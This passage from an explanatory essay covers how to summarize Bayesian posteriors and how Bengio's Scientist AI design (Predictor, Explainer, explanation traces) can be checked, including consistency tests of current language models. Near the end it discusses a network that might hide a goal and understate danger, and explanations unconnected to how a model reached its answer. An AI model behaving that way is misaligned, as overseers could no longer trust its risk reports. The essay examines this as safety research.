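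One of their examples is a classic data set on the heat that 13 cement mixtures gave off as they hardened. Four ingredients might matter, which allows 16 models. The ingredients have probabilities of 95, 73, 43 and 55 percent, so the median model includes ingredients 1, 2 and 4. The table shows the six most probable models, and its last column gives the extra squared error expected from using each one instead of the full average.

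| Ingredients in the model | Weight | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 27.5% | 8.19 |
| 1, 2, 4 (median model) | 19.1% | 0.18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 17.1% | 1.21 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 16.0% | 1.71 |
| 1, 4 | 10.8% | 29.73 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5.0% | 0.47 |

The most probable model leaves out ingredient 4, although the models that include it together have 55 percent of the weight. Its extra error is about 45 times that of the median model. Even the model with all four ingredients, which has only 5 percent of the weight, predicts better than the most probable model.

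The reason is easiest to see when the variables are uncorrelated. The full average then multiplies each variable's effect by the probability $p_i$ that the variable belongs in the model. A single model has to use either the whole effect ($l_i = 1$) or none of it ($l_i = 0$), so its extra error is

$$\sum_i b_i^2\, q_i\, (l_i - p_i)^2$$

where $b_i$ is the size of the effect and $q_i$ is the average squared value of the variable. Each term is smallest if the model includes the variable when $p_i$ is above one half and drops it when $p_i$ is below. The median model is therefore the best single substitute for the average. Barbieri and Berger's proofs need fairly strict conditions, which the cement data don't meet because the ingredients are correlated, but the median model did best there anyway. In simulations with a curve that no candidate model could match exactly, it had a lower error than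 the most probable model in eight of nine settings and tied in the ninth.

The median model predicts well because it is close to the average, but it may be quite unlikely to be true. In one analysis of a chemical process, it had 13 percent of the weight and the most probable model had 46 percent, yet the median model's expected error was slightly smaller. Barbieri and Berger don't recommend the prior used for that result. A user who took the median model for the most probable theory would be mistaken.

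The median model can also fail badly when several features carry nearly the same information. Suppose three theories each predict a disease from a different blood marker, and the three markers almost always rise and fall together. If each theory has a third of the weight, no marker reaches 50 percent, so the median model contains none of them and predicts nothing useful. Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, conclude that correlation usually makes the median model slightly less accurate and harms the most probable model more. In a simplified case with exact copies of one variable, they show that the best model includes a copy whenever the probability that at least one of them belongs is above 50 percent. For the blood markers, that probability is 100 percent. A scientist AI could apply the same correction, but only if it recognized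 that the three markers were interchangeable.

For a safety question, the cutoff is the bigger problem. The chemical reaction in the harmful theories has a probability of 7 percent, so a median model leaves it out, though it still appears in the list of probabilities.

### Arrows that form a loop

*Learning Bayesian networks* (2023) applies the same rule to causal graphs and keeps every arrow with a probability above one half. *Bayesian structure learning and sampling of Bayesian networks* (2021) reports a test in which this worked well on simulated data from a known graph. With 100 observations, the most probable graph had 159 correct connections and 39 false ones. The graph of connections with a probability above 50 percent also had 159 correct connections, but only 28 false ones. Raising the cutoff to 95 percent left 140 correct connections and no false ones.

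But the arrows that pass the cutoff may not fit together. Suppose a posterior gives a third of its weight to each of these causal chains:

- poor sleep → low mood → little exercise
- low mood → little exercise → poor sleep
- little exercise → poor sleep → low mood

Each of the three arrows appears in two of the chains, so each has a probability of 67 percent. Together they form a loop in which poor sleep eventually causes itself, which no hypothesis in the posterior allows.

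Poor sleep reduces exercise only in the first chain, so the probability that it does is 33 percent. The probability of the reverse, that little exercise causes poor sleep, is 67 percent. Someone who saw only the arrow probabilities could easily draw the wrong conclusion, that poor sleep probably reduces exercise, because poor sleep probably lowers mood and low mood probably reduces exercise.

A higher cutoff prevents only short loops. Every hypothesis lacks at least one arrow of any given loop, so the probabilities of the $k$ arrows in a loop add up to at most $k-1$. A cutoff above 67 percent therefore excludes loops of three arrows. But in a loop of 100 arrows, each could have a probability of 99 percent.

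*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) warns about the same problem. *Causal Discovery on Higher-Order Interactions* (2025) explains that it arises because the ban on loops makes the arrows depend on one another. In the example, the arrow from poor sleep to low mood has a probability of 67 percent by itself, but zero if the other two arrows are present.

One solution is to report a whole graph from the posterior. The software package *cyclinbayes* (Lee, Wong and Ni, 2026) selects the sampled graph with the smallest weighted average distance to the others. One of its distance measures counts the pairs of variables that two graphs connect differently. Any two of the three chains differ in two pairs, so all three have an average distance of 4/3 and the choice between them is arbitrary. The loop differs from each chain in only one pair, so its average distance is 1, and by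 this measure the impossible graph is closer to the posterior than any of the hypotheses.

The package can also calculate the probability that several arrows occur together. It would give zero for the loop and 33 percent for each chain, which clears up the confusion. But the user has to ask about the right combination, and 210 possible arrows form 21,945 pairs and about 1.5 million triples.

### Why groups in evolutionary trees fit together

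Biologists often have to summarize posteriors over evolutionary trees, which show how organisms or viruses descend from common ancestors. Each feature is a group made up of all the sampled descendants of one ancestor. Two groups can fit into the same tree if one contains the other or they share no members.

A *majority-rule consensus tree* keeps every group that appears in trees with more than half of the weight. These groups always fit into one tree. The probabilities of any two of them add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one tree in the posterior must contain both. And if every two groups in a collection fit into a tree together, the whole collection does too. This isn't true of causal arrows, because any two arrows from the loop occur together in one of the chains, but no chain can contain all three.

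A consensus tree can still be a poor guide to the posterior. *The effect of non-reversibility on inferring rooted phylogenies* (2015) gives an example with five sampled trees of six species, A to F. Two of the five are identical, and their first branching separates A and B from the rest. The consensus tree first separates A, B and C from D, E and F, which only one of the five trees does. The consensus tree therefore has a probability of 20 percent, while the tree that was sampled twice has 40 percent.

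With real data, a sampler may never visit the same tree twice, so nobody can find the most probable tree by counting. For years, users of the popular program BEAST have instead shown the *maximum clade credibility tree*, the sampled tree whose groups have the highest product of probabilities. *HIPSTR* (Baele, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree from well-supported groups that fit together, even if no sampled tree contains them all. A variant, MrHIPSTR, gives priority to groups found in at least half of the samples. The table shows how many of these majority groups each method includes.

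| Virus genomes | Sampled trees | Different groups in the samples | Majority groups | In the best sampled tree | In HIPSTR | In MrHIPSTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, 516 | 18,002 | 856,780 | 177 | 160 | 176 | 177 |
| Ebola, 1,610 | 1,000 | 287,521 | 634 | 587 | 633 | 634 |
| SARS-CoV-2, 3,959 | 1,000 | 660,494 | 1,325 | 1,214 | 1,305 | 1,325 |
| SARS-CoV-2, 15,616 | 500 | 3,539,556 | 3,980 | 3,693 | 3,980 | 3,980 |

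(It is a coincidence that one data set has 1,610 genomes, the same as the number of hypotheses in the running example.)

A tree that shows every branching among 516 genomes has 515 groups, so a consensus tree with only the 177 majority groups leaves about two-thirds of the structure open. MrHIPSTR fills the gaps with less probable groups. In its tree for the largest data set, half of the groups have a probability of 4.4 percent or less, and a reader who didn't check the probabilities might believe the whole tree.

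The choice of summary can also change the practical conclusion. In the smaller Ebola data set, from an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, part of the best sampled tree implies that the virus spread from the health zone of Mandima to Beni, back to Mandima, and then to Beni again. The HIPSTR tree implies a single introduction to Beni. Both trees summarize the same posterior, but officials could reach different views about how much travel between the zones mattered depending on which tree they saw.

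Building a summary from parts can reveal a hypothesis that the sampler missed. In *Accurate Bayesian phylogenetic point estimation using a tree distribution*, Berling, Klawitter and colleagues (2025) start with seven samples of three different trees, which appear three, two and two times. They estimate how often each group splits in each way, then multiply these frequencies to get the probability of a whole tree. The most probable tree isn't among the samples. It combines the most common first split with the most common later one and has a probability of 12/49, or about 24 percent, compared with 9/49, or about 18 percent, for the most frequently sampled tree.

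This calculation assumes that different parts of a tree vary independently. A scientist AI could assemble a best theory from common parts in the same way if the theory's parts were also roughly independent. Combining the most common parts of the three chains would produce the loop.

Another option is to show all the sampled trees instead of choosing one. *Looking for trees in the forest* describes DensiTree, a program that draws the trees on top of one another with transparent lines. The lines merge into a clear branch where the trees agree and blur where they disagree. This requires hypotheses that people can draw in the same space, which wouldn't be true of most theories written in words.

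### Sentences that are each probably true

Many users will want a summary in sentences, and a natural rule is to state everything that is at least, say, 95 percent probable. But statements chosen this way can contradict each other, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 with the *lottery paradox*. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 percent chance of losing. A person who follows the rule will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together these statements imply that no ticket will win, but the person also accepts that one will, since that is certain.

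The posterior of 1,610 hypotheses works in the same way. Each of the ten leading hypotheses is 98 percent likely to be false, and each of the others is 99.95 percent likely to be false. By the 95 percent rule, the system could reject all 1,610, although the weights are calculated on the assumption that one of them is true.

A report that rejects only some of the theories is more dangerous than one that rejects them all, which would fool nobody. Suppose an engineer asks about the 140 harmful theories one at a time, and the system answers each time, with 99.95 percent confidence, that the theory is false. The engineer concludes that the action is safe. The probability of that is only 93 percent, too low for the system to have been allowed to say it.

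Kyburg responded by letting people accept each statement without accepting their combination. That avoids the contradiction, but readers would then have to treat each sentence of a summary separately and could not reason from them together.

In David Makinson's *preface paradox*, from 1965, a careful author believes every statement in a new book but admits in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. A long summary from a scientist AI would have the same problem. If it has 20 independent sentences, each with a 95 percent probability of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent.

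If the designers want the whole summary to be at least 95 percent probable, they can divide the allowed 5 percent chance of error equally among its 20 sentences, so that each must be at least 99.75 percent probable. This works whether or not the sentences are independent. But fewer sentences qualify, and the requirement gets stricter as the summary gets longer.

Probabilities near 100 percent aren't needed to create a contradiction. Suppose three equally weighted hypotheses agree that a drug is harmful exactly when it both reaches the brain and binds to a certain receptor:

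| | Reaches the brain | Binds to the receptor | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis 2 | yes | no | no |
| Hypothesis 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A summary of the majority position on each question would include the claims that the drug reaches the brain, that it binds to the receptor, that any drug which does both is harmful, and that this drug is not harmful. The summary contradicts itself even though each hypothesis is consistent. Philosophers and legal scholars call this the *discursive dilemma*. It first came up in discussions of courts where several judges vote on both the verdict and the reasons for it.

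Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that combine any set of consistent individual opinions, treat all individuals alike, and decide every statement by the same method. When the statements are linked, as in the table, no such rule always gives complete and consistent answers. Equally weighted hypotheses correspond exactly to the individuals in this theorem.

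A system could avoid the contradiction by leaving out either the conclusion or the reasons. If it reported only the majority view on the two reasons, the user would infer that the drug is harmful, although the probability of harm is only 33 percent. If it reported only the conclusion, the user would get the right answer but no reasons for it. Reporting all three probabilities, 67, 67 and 33 percent, also avoids the contradiction, but a user who multiplied the first two would get 44 percent instead of 33. The table of hypotheses explains the 33 percent best, and with only three rows it is easy to read.

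### Leitgeb's stability rule

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb developed the main proposal for accepting statements without these contradictions. His stability rule selects a core set of hypotheses and accepts only what each of them implies. If any core hypothesis is true, all the accepted statements are true, so they can't contradict one another and people can safely combine them.

The core must be *stable*, meaning its probability would stay above one half no matter what a person learned, as long as it was compatible with at least one hypothesis in the core. This is easy to check, because it holds exactly when the core has all the weight or each hypothesis in it outweighs all the hypotheses outside it put together. Every accepted statement is at least as probable as the core.

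In Madigan and Raftery's heart disease example, the top two causal models form a stable core, because even the second has 40 percent of the weight, while all the models outside the core have only 9 percent combined. A doctor could accept every arrow the two models share, and anything that follows from those arrows, with about 91 percent confidence that all of it is true.

The rule supports far fewer conclusions when the weight is spread out. In the posterior of 1,610 hypotheses, a core of the ten leading hypotheses would leave 80 percent of the weight outside, while each of the ten has only 2 percent. Leaving out even one tail hypothesis fails the test, because it weighs as much as each tail hypothesis still in the core. The only stable core is the entire set, so the system could state only what all 1,610 hypotheses agree on. For the three chains, the rule accepts none of the arrows. The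 rule is most informative when a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, but in that case a person could read those hypotheses directly.

The rule also accepts different claims depending on how the system divides up the possibilities. If the system merged the 1,610 hypotheses into two, "harm" and "no harm", then "no harm" would outweigh "harm" by 93 to 7 and form a stable core, so the system could state that the action is safe. Leitgeb accepts that what people should believe depends on the question they are considering. But this dependence seems a strong reason for a safety report to always include the 7 percent probability of harm.

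### Simple models that imitate the average

A summary can also describe the predictions instead of the theories. A *surrogate* is a simple model fitted to imitate the predictions of a more complicated one. Woody, Carvalho and Murray (2020), in *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization*, propose a method that works as follows:

1. Fit the most accurate Bayesian model available, without worrying about whether people can read it.
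2. Choose a simple type of summary, such as a straight-line formula, and find the one that comes closest to the full model's average predictions.
3. Measure what share of the variation in the full model's predictions the summary reproduces, and how much larger its errors are.
4. Look for patterns in what the summary misses. If there are any, allow a richer summary or concentrate on a smaller region, and repeat.

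They try this on house values in California's census tracts. The full model predicts values from household income, population, number of rooms, longitude and latitude.

| Summary | Share of variation reproduced | Increase in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line effect for each variable | 66% | 57% |
| Curved effect for each variable | 76% | 40% |
| The same, with longitude and latitude combined | 81% | 35% |

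Woody and colleagues stopped at the third summary. Letting the effect of income also vary with location would have noticeably improved the fit, but they judged that it would make the summary too hard to interpret. Fitting summaries to smaller areas usually improved the fit, except in Los Angeles County. They suggest that house prices there may follow patterns too complex for a straight-line formula.

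The summary also has its own uncertainty. The researchers draw many functions from the posterior and fit the simple formula to each one, which gives a range of formulas. Because they use the data only to compute the posterior, they can try several types of summary without biasing these ranges.

This feature can reveal a problem that is not visible from a single surrogate. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses that each put a sudden jump in risk at a different dose, a straight-line surrogate reproduces nearly 100 percent of the variation in the average. But if the user fits a line to each hypothesis, with doses spread evenly from 0 to 100 milligrams, the lines reproduce only 50 percent of the variation on average, and no line reproduces more than 75 percent. The user can tell from these poor fits that the gentle slope exists only in the average.

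*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework* treats the choice of a surrogate as a decision with two costs. It looks for the simple model $S$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(P_{\text{full}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,P_S(\cdot \mid x_i)\big) + \alpha \times \text{complexity}(S)$$

The first part measures how far the surrogate's predictions are from the full model's, using relative entropy averaged over $n$ cases. The second part penalizes complexity, such as the number of leaves on a decision tree, and the user sets the size of the penalty through $\alpha$.

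The paper mainly argues that readability should affect the choice of summary and not the prior, because users want it but it isn't evidence about how the world works. This is a fair objection to the extra training term in Bengio's 2024 post, which would favor hypotheses that translate well into natural language. The objection is weaker against the preference for short hypotheses, because many people defend that preference as a guide to the truth.

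A surrogate tree with ten leaves predicted baseball players' salaries with a typical error of 755, lower than either of two rival methods. One rival, which also imitates a large model with a single tree, had an error of 1,020 with about 15 leaves on average. The other, which keeps a collection of small trees, had an error of 783 and used about 35 nodes.

The paper also fits surrogates to single predictions. For Boston house prices, small trees approximated the full model more closely than LIME, a widely used explanation method, when LIME was limited to two variables, about as many as the trees used. The average squared error was 2.94 for the trees and 4.86 for LIME. With three variables, LIME's error fell to 2.48.

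The trees were also unstable. When the researchers resampled the data and fitted new trees, the average dissimilarity between trees ranged from 0.62 to 0.83 across data sets, where 1 means that no questions match. Two users with slightly different data could therefore receive very different explanations, even if the predictions hardly changed.

A surrogate can also fit well on average but be badly wrong in rare cases. Suppose a full model predicts a drug's risk for 10,000 patients. It predicts 2 percent for the younger half and 12 percent for the older half, except for five older patients with a rare gene, whose risk is 60 percent. A surrogate that uses only age predicts 2 percent for younger patients and about 12 percent for older ones. It reproduces about 96 percent of the variation in the model's predictions, but underestimates the risk for those five by 48 percentage points.

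Analysts may leave out rare cases on purpose. When Woody and colleagues looked for combinations of variables to add to their housing summary, they excluded population because the pattern involving it covered a tiny share of census tracts. That made sense for describing California's housing market, but the same decision about the drug would remove the gene from the summary.

Both methods let users choose which cases to fit the surrogate to. A doctor who fitted one only to patients with the gene would see the 60 percent, but would first have to suspect that the gene mattered. Software could instead search for the cases where the surrogate and the full model disagree most. It would put the five patients at the top of the list if the cases it checked included someone with the gene.

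## When a neural network does the averaging

Every summary so far started from a list of hypotheses with known weights, but a scientist AI won't have a complete list. A neural network will estimate the average instead, and people may be unable to tell how it reached its estimate even if they could read every hypothesis.

### Why the system has to estimate the sum

In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with wet grass. A causal model gives the probability that the grass is wet if it is raining. To find the probability that it is raining if the grass is wet, the system has to consider every combination of other things that could have wet the grass, such as snow or a sprinkler. Most questions leave many such possibilities unstated, and each additional yes-or-no possibility doubles the number of cases, even within a single hypothesis.

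A neural network can do most of the averaging in advance. The designers would train it toward the correct probabilities, using made-up examples drawn from the world model. It could then answer a new question in one quick pass, without listing any hypotheses. The system can generate as many examples as its computing power allows, so a shortage of real data doesn't limit how closely the network approximates the average.

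The network will still make errors. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting doubt "computational uncertainty", because more computation would reduce it but more observations would not. They suggest putting a confidence interval around each estimate. If the network puts the risk of an action at 0.8 percent, with an interval from 0.3 to 2 percent, a cautious guardrail with a 1 percent limit would reject the action because the risk could exceed the limit. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will never be perfect, so the system should decline to answer a question when it estimates that its answer would be unreliable.

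A confidence interval doesn't explain an answer, though. According to the 2025 plan, the network's direct answer "will generally remain uninterpretable", like the intuitions of human experts. A physicist may know the equations for flowing water but rely in daily life on quick approximations that are hard to put into words.

As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues propose letting users question any part of an explanation more deeply. A pharmacologist who reads that a drug probably reaches the brain could ask why, and learn that its molecules are small and dissolve in fat. But the questions have to stop somewhere. If every explanation has five statements, someone who follows all of them through three levels will read 155 statements, and the probabilities of the last 125 come straight from the network. The questioning is still useful if those last statements are easier to check than the original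 answer, as when a laboratory can measure whether a molecule dissolves in fat.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The June 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues builds explanations into the calculation. The Predictor, the network that estimates probabilities, can answer directly, which Bengio and colleagues compare to fast human intuition and describe as potentially incoherent. The slower route has four steps:

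1. The Explainer proposes a small set of statements relevant to the question. It may also propose how they depend on one another.
2. The Predictor gives the probability that each statement is true, and the system uses these probabilities to draw a truth value for each.
3. The Predictor gives the probability of the answer, assuming those truth values.
4. The system repeats this with other sets and averages the results.

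The earlier drug's 7 percent risk depends on three conditions: the drug has to reach the brain, bind to a certain receptor and resist being broken down. The Predictor should give a risk near zero if the system draws "true" for the first two and "false" for the third, and near 100 percent if it draws "true" for all three. Over many draws, the average approaches 7 percent.

The system can return the proposed statements as an explanation trace alongside the probability. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a first guess would. The Explainer only proposes statements to consider, and the Predictor supplies all the probabilities. A far-fetched statement therefore does little damage to the answer as long as the Predictor assigns it a low probability.

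### What a trace leaves out

An explanation trace is a sample, so it doesn't survey the whole mixture. Suppose the system averages over 20 sets of statements, and each set leads to a definite yes or no about harm. If the true average is 7 percent, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{20}} \approx 0.057$$

or 5.7 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the risk itself. The system would need about 650 sets to bring the error down to one point.

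The actual error may be much smaller, because the Predictor returns a probability for each set rather than a yes or no. If the statements change the risk only a little, to 4 percent in half of the sets and 10 percent in the other half, the standard error for 20 sets is only about 0.7 percentage points. The system could also avoid random draws when there are few statements. Three statements have only eight combinations of truth values, so it could weigh them all.

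But a smaller error can come with a worse explanation. In the example with 4 and 10 percent, the statements account for only about 1.4 percent of the variance in whether harm occurs. The network accounted for the rest internally. In an extreme case, the Explainer might propose only that the drug dissolves in water, and the Predictor might put the risk at 7 percent whether or not it does. Every set of statements would then give exactly the right answer, but the trace would explain nothing about the risk.

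If whole theories are drawn at random and none of 20 predicts harm, their average is zero. The Predictor can still give the correct 7 percent when the trace leaves out the dangerous chemical reaction, because it is supposed to allow for everything the statements don't mention. The user gets a better estimate but may never learn about the reaction.

The 2025 plan suggests training the system to look for short explanations that make the answer less uncertain, which would favor the reaction over the remark about water. Users could also check a trace by asking for the risk estimate with each statement assumed true and then assumed false. If the two estimates match for every statement, something else is producing the risk estimate.

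### What connects the trace to the answer

A language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The slower route offers some protection against this, because the statements' probabilities enter the calculation and changing one can change the result. A direct answer has no such connection to an explanation that the user requests afterward, unless training creates one.

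The training objective in the 2026 design penalizes inconsistent probabilities. For example, the Predictor would incur a penalty if it gave the three conditions probabilities of 50, 40 and 35 percent, treated them as independent and sufficient for harm, but directly estimated the risk of harm at 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues argue that training therefore penalizes explanations that are plausible at every step but wrong in their conclusion.

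Checking that the probabilities in one explanation match the network's answer proves little. A 7 percent risk is consistent with a 10 percent chance of a reaction that causes harm 70 percent of the time, and also with a 50 percent chance of one that causes harm 14 percent of the time. A network that reached 7 percent in some other way could offer either explanation. The checks are harder to pass when the same statement appears in many explanations. For example, the probability that the drug reaches the brain also has to fit the Predictor's answers about side effects, doses and similar molecules.

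Bengio and colleagues concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which is how to make an AI's answers reflect the information it contains. The network may hold information that it can't express as statements, and that information would never appear in a trace.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that the system might answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out, but that people could trust it when it was highly confident. The 2026 paper makes the claim about high confidence precise. With a margin of 10 percent, for example, it counts a failure when the Predictor gives a probability below 5 percent and the true posterior is above 10 percent, or when the Predictor gives more than 95 percent and the posterior is below 90 percent. Such failures become rare, assuming training brings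 the Predictor close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask, but any particular question could still be an exception.

### Testing today's language models for consistency

LawZero has not yet published tests of a finished Predictor, but researchers can check whether existing language models already have the consistency it needs. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records and asked for the probability of some event. In separate conversations, he asked how likely each possible hidden cause was and how likely the event would be under each. The direct answer should match the average over the causes:

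$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

In one item, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One of them, a gazette with a poor track record, says it won't. The correct probability that the gazette is a careful source is 25.8 percent. The plant has an 11.4 percent chance of closing if the gazette is careful and a 37.4 percent chance if it is careless, so the weighted average is 30.7 percent. A model that gave the first three figures but answered 40 percent when asked directly for the chance of closure would be inconsistent.

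Other items involve faults in a pump, tables of battery tests, and claims that combine several facts about invented people and companies. Some items state every probability, while others use words such as "usually". All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, and none had received Scientist AI's training.

Potash measured the gap between the two answers mainly in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Near 50 percent, 0.1 log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. At 7 percent, a gap of 0.3 would change the answer to about 5.3 or 9.2 percent, depending on its direction. He also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from inconsistency that stays the same across wordings.

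| Model | Average gap, log-odds | Average gap, percentage points | Persistent gap, log-odds | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
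| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

(The persistent gap is a root mean square over a smaller set of questions, so it can exceed the average gap. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model produces.)

The two most consistent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average and reasoned the least. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, longer reasoning didn't make a model's answers more consistent either.

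The persistent gap matters most for a system that averages many samples. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scatter at random, so asking it several times would help. Much of Gemini's inconsistency would remain however many times it was asked. There is clear evidence of a persistent gap in Gemini, DeepSeek and Haiku, and of a much smaller one in GPT. Raising the number of sampled sets from 20 to 2,000 would cut a standard error of 5.7 points to about 0.6, but it wouldn't remove a persistent gap. A fixed correction wouldn't either, because the gaps mostly differ from one question to the next.

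The models did well when a question was a plain calculation. When questions involved verbal descriptions and several linked claims, the average gap rose to 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Scientist AI's questions would usually be closer to the second kind.

Averaging over the causes didn't reliably bring the answer closer to the truth. Across all questions, the average was closer than the direct answer only 39 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the two answers differed widely, the average was closer in 64 percent of cases for Gemini but only 28 percent for Haiku. A user who sees a large gap knows that at least one answer is wrong but can't tell which one.

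### Consistent answers that are still wrong

Potash's results suggest that training for consistency could work on small problems, since two models come close without it. In every model, answers with large gaps had errors roughly two to five times as large as those with small gaps, so a user could treat a large gap as a warning even without knowing the correct answer. A network trained to eliminate gaps might still make errors, but users would lose this warning.

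The gap already misses much of the error in GPT-6.1 Sol, which has an average gap of 0.08 log-odds and an average error of 0.34. Part of that error comes from questions where the model has to guess what number a word like "usually" stands for, but a scientist AI that reads ordinary language would have the same difficulty.

Another experiment suggests that explanations can make an AI's answers agree more without making them more accurate. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model forecast how planned changes to software for predicting chemical toxicity would affect the software's accuracy. With an AI-written explanation of the change, two forecasts for the same case differed by 64.5 percent less than without one, but the average error fell only from 0.0206 to 0.0204. An explanation written for another case reduced the disagreement by 59.1 percent. The other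 case involved the same change to the same task and differed only in its random seed, so this result is weaker evidence against the explanations than it may seem.

In a separate test, the researchers wrote an explanation based on a mechanism they knew to be correct. The average error fell by 2.6 percentage points, even though repeated forecasts disagreed more with each other. So a good explanation can make forecasts more accurate, but close agreement among the 20 sets in a trace would be weak evidence that the answer is right.

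Potash's test was also easier than Scientist AI's task. He chose the hidden causes himself, there were only two or three possibilities at a time, and all the correct probabilities for events and causes lay between 10 and 90 percent. A 7 percent risk of serious harm falls outside that range. A Predictor would need similar tests on rare events, with the Explainer choosing the statements.

### Objections to the estimator

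*Words may change their meaning inside the network.* When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, he said the meaning of the unobserved statements could drift. The network might use "the drug is safe" to mean something like "experts say the drug is safe", and a reader of the trace wouldn't notice. The 2026 design marks most training text as something a person claimed and keeps a separate form for facts. When the Explainer explains why someone wrote a claim, it has to include whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect one fact to explain many people's statements, so a distorted meaning should fit the data badly. They suggest testing this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Such tests seem essential, because an error shared by many sources could fit the data quite well.

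*The network may hide a goal.* It could give coherent explanations in general but underestimate danger whenever that served the goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in training would reward this, and that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example of a mental-health chatbot, serious harm requires a guardrail to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They present this number only as an illustration. The errors may not be independent, because a single mistaken belief about one kind of message could cause all of them. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, but it depends on how rare dangerous networks are, which nobody can currently compute. It also doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computation rather than a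 hidden goal.

An online critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the plan needs a formal language for describing reality, which researchers have tried to develop for decades and which may be impossible. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio proposes using natural language instead, so that nobody has to write a formula for harm. This largely answers the objection, but users then depend on the network to interpret the words.

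The same critique says that a system that never acts can't learn causes, because no amount of passive data is enough to identify the correct causal model. The designers agree that passive data isn't enough, which is one reason they keep rival models, and people can supply results from experiments. The Predictor also has to answer questions about what would happen if someone intervened. Potash found that the seven models usually kept such questions separate from questions about what people had merely observed, but failed to do so in two of 70 comparisons. In one, DeepSeek gave a 67 percent chance that a battery would keep its capacity if charged slowly, which was the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The correct figure for charging any battery slowly was about 60 percent, which also followed from DeepSeek's own answers about the separate production lines.

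### Two sources of opacity

A scientist AI's answer can be hard to understand because it averages over too many hypotheses, or because the network that estimates the average is unreadable. Either problem can occur without the other. The posterior with 1,610 hypotheses was hard to survey even though a computer could do the sum exactly. Go has only one hypothesis, a page of rules, but nobody can read the network that chooses a strong move.

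Most remedies help mainly with one of these problems:

| Remedy | Too many hypotheses | Unreadable network |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping hypotheses or listing their common features | Shortens what a person has to read | No help, since the network estimates the probabilities |
| Explanation trace | Shows a sample of what matters | Shows which statements entered the calculation, but not how the network judged them |
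| Further questions | Let a user explore one part at a time | Lead to smaller claims that may be easier to check |
| Consistency tests | No help | Reveal some errors |
| Confidence intervals | No help | Indicate how large the error may be |
| More computing power | No help | Makes the answers more accurate, but not more readable |

The network also makes it easier to learn how probable a feature is, because a user can ask about it directly instead of collecting all the hypotheses that have it. The user can ask how probable it is that the drug reaches the brain, that it binds to the receptor, and that it does both. The third answer lets the user work out how the two features are related, which their separate probabilities don't show, but the user still has to think of asking for it.

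People may not need to read the network if they can show that it averages correctly, just as few people need to know how a calculator finds a square root. Researchers could test this on causal graphs with up to about 20 variables, where a computer can compute the exact average. They could hide the exact answers from the network, ask it thousands of questions, and look especially at rare events that depend on the tail. Larger problems have no exact answer to compare with, so researchers would have to rely on consistency tests and on how well the predictions turn out.
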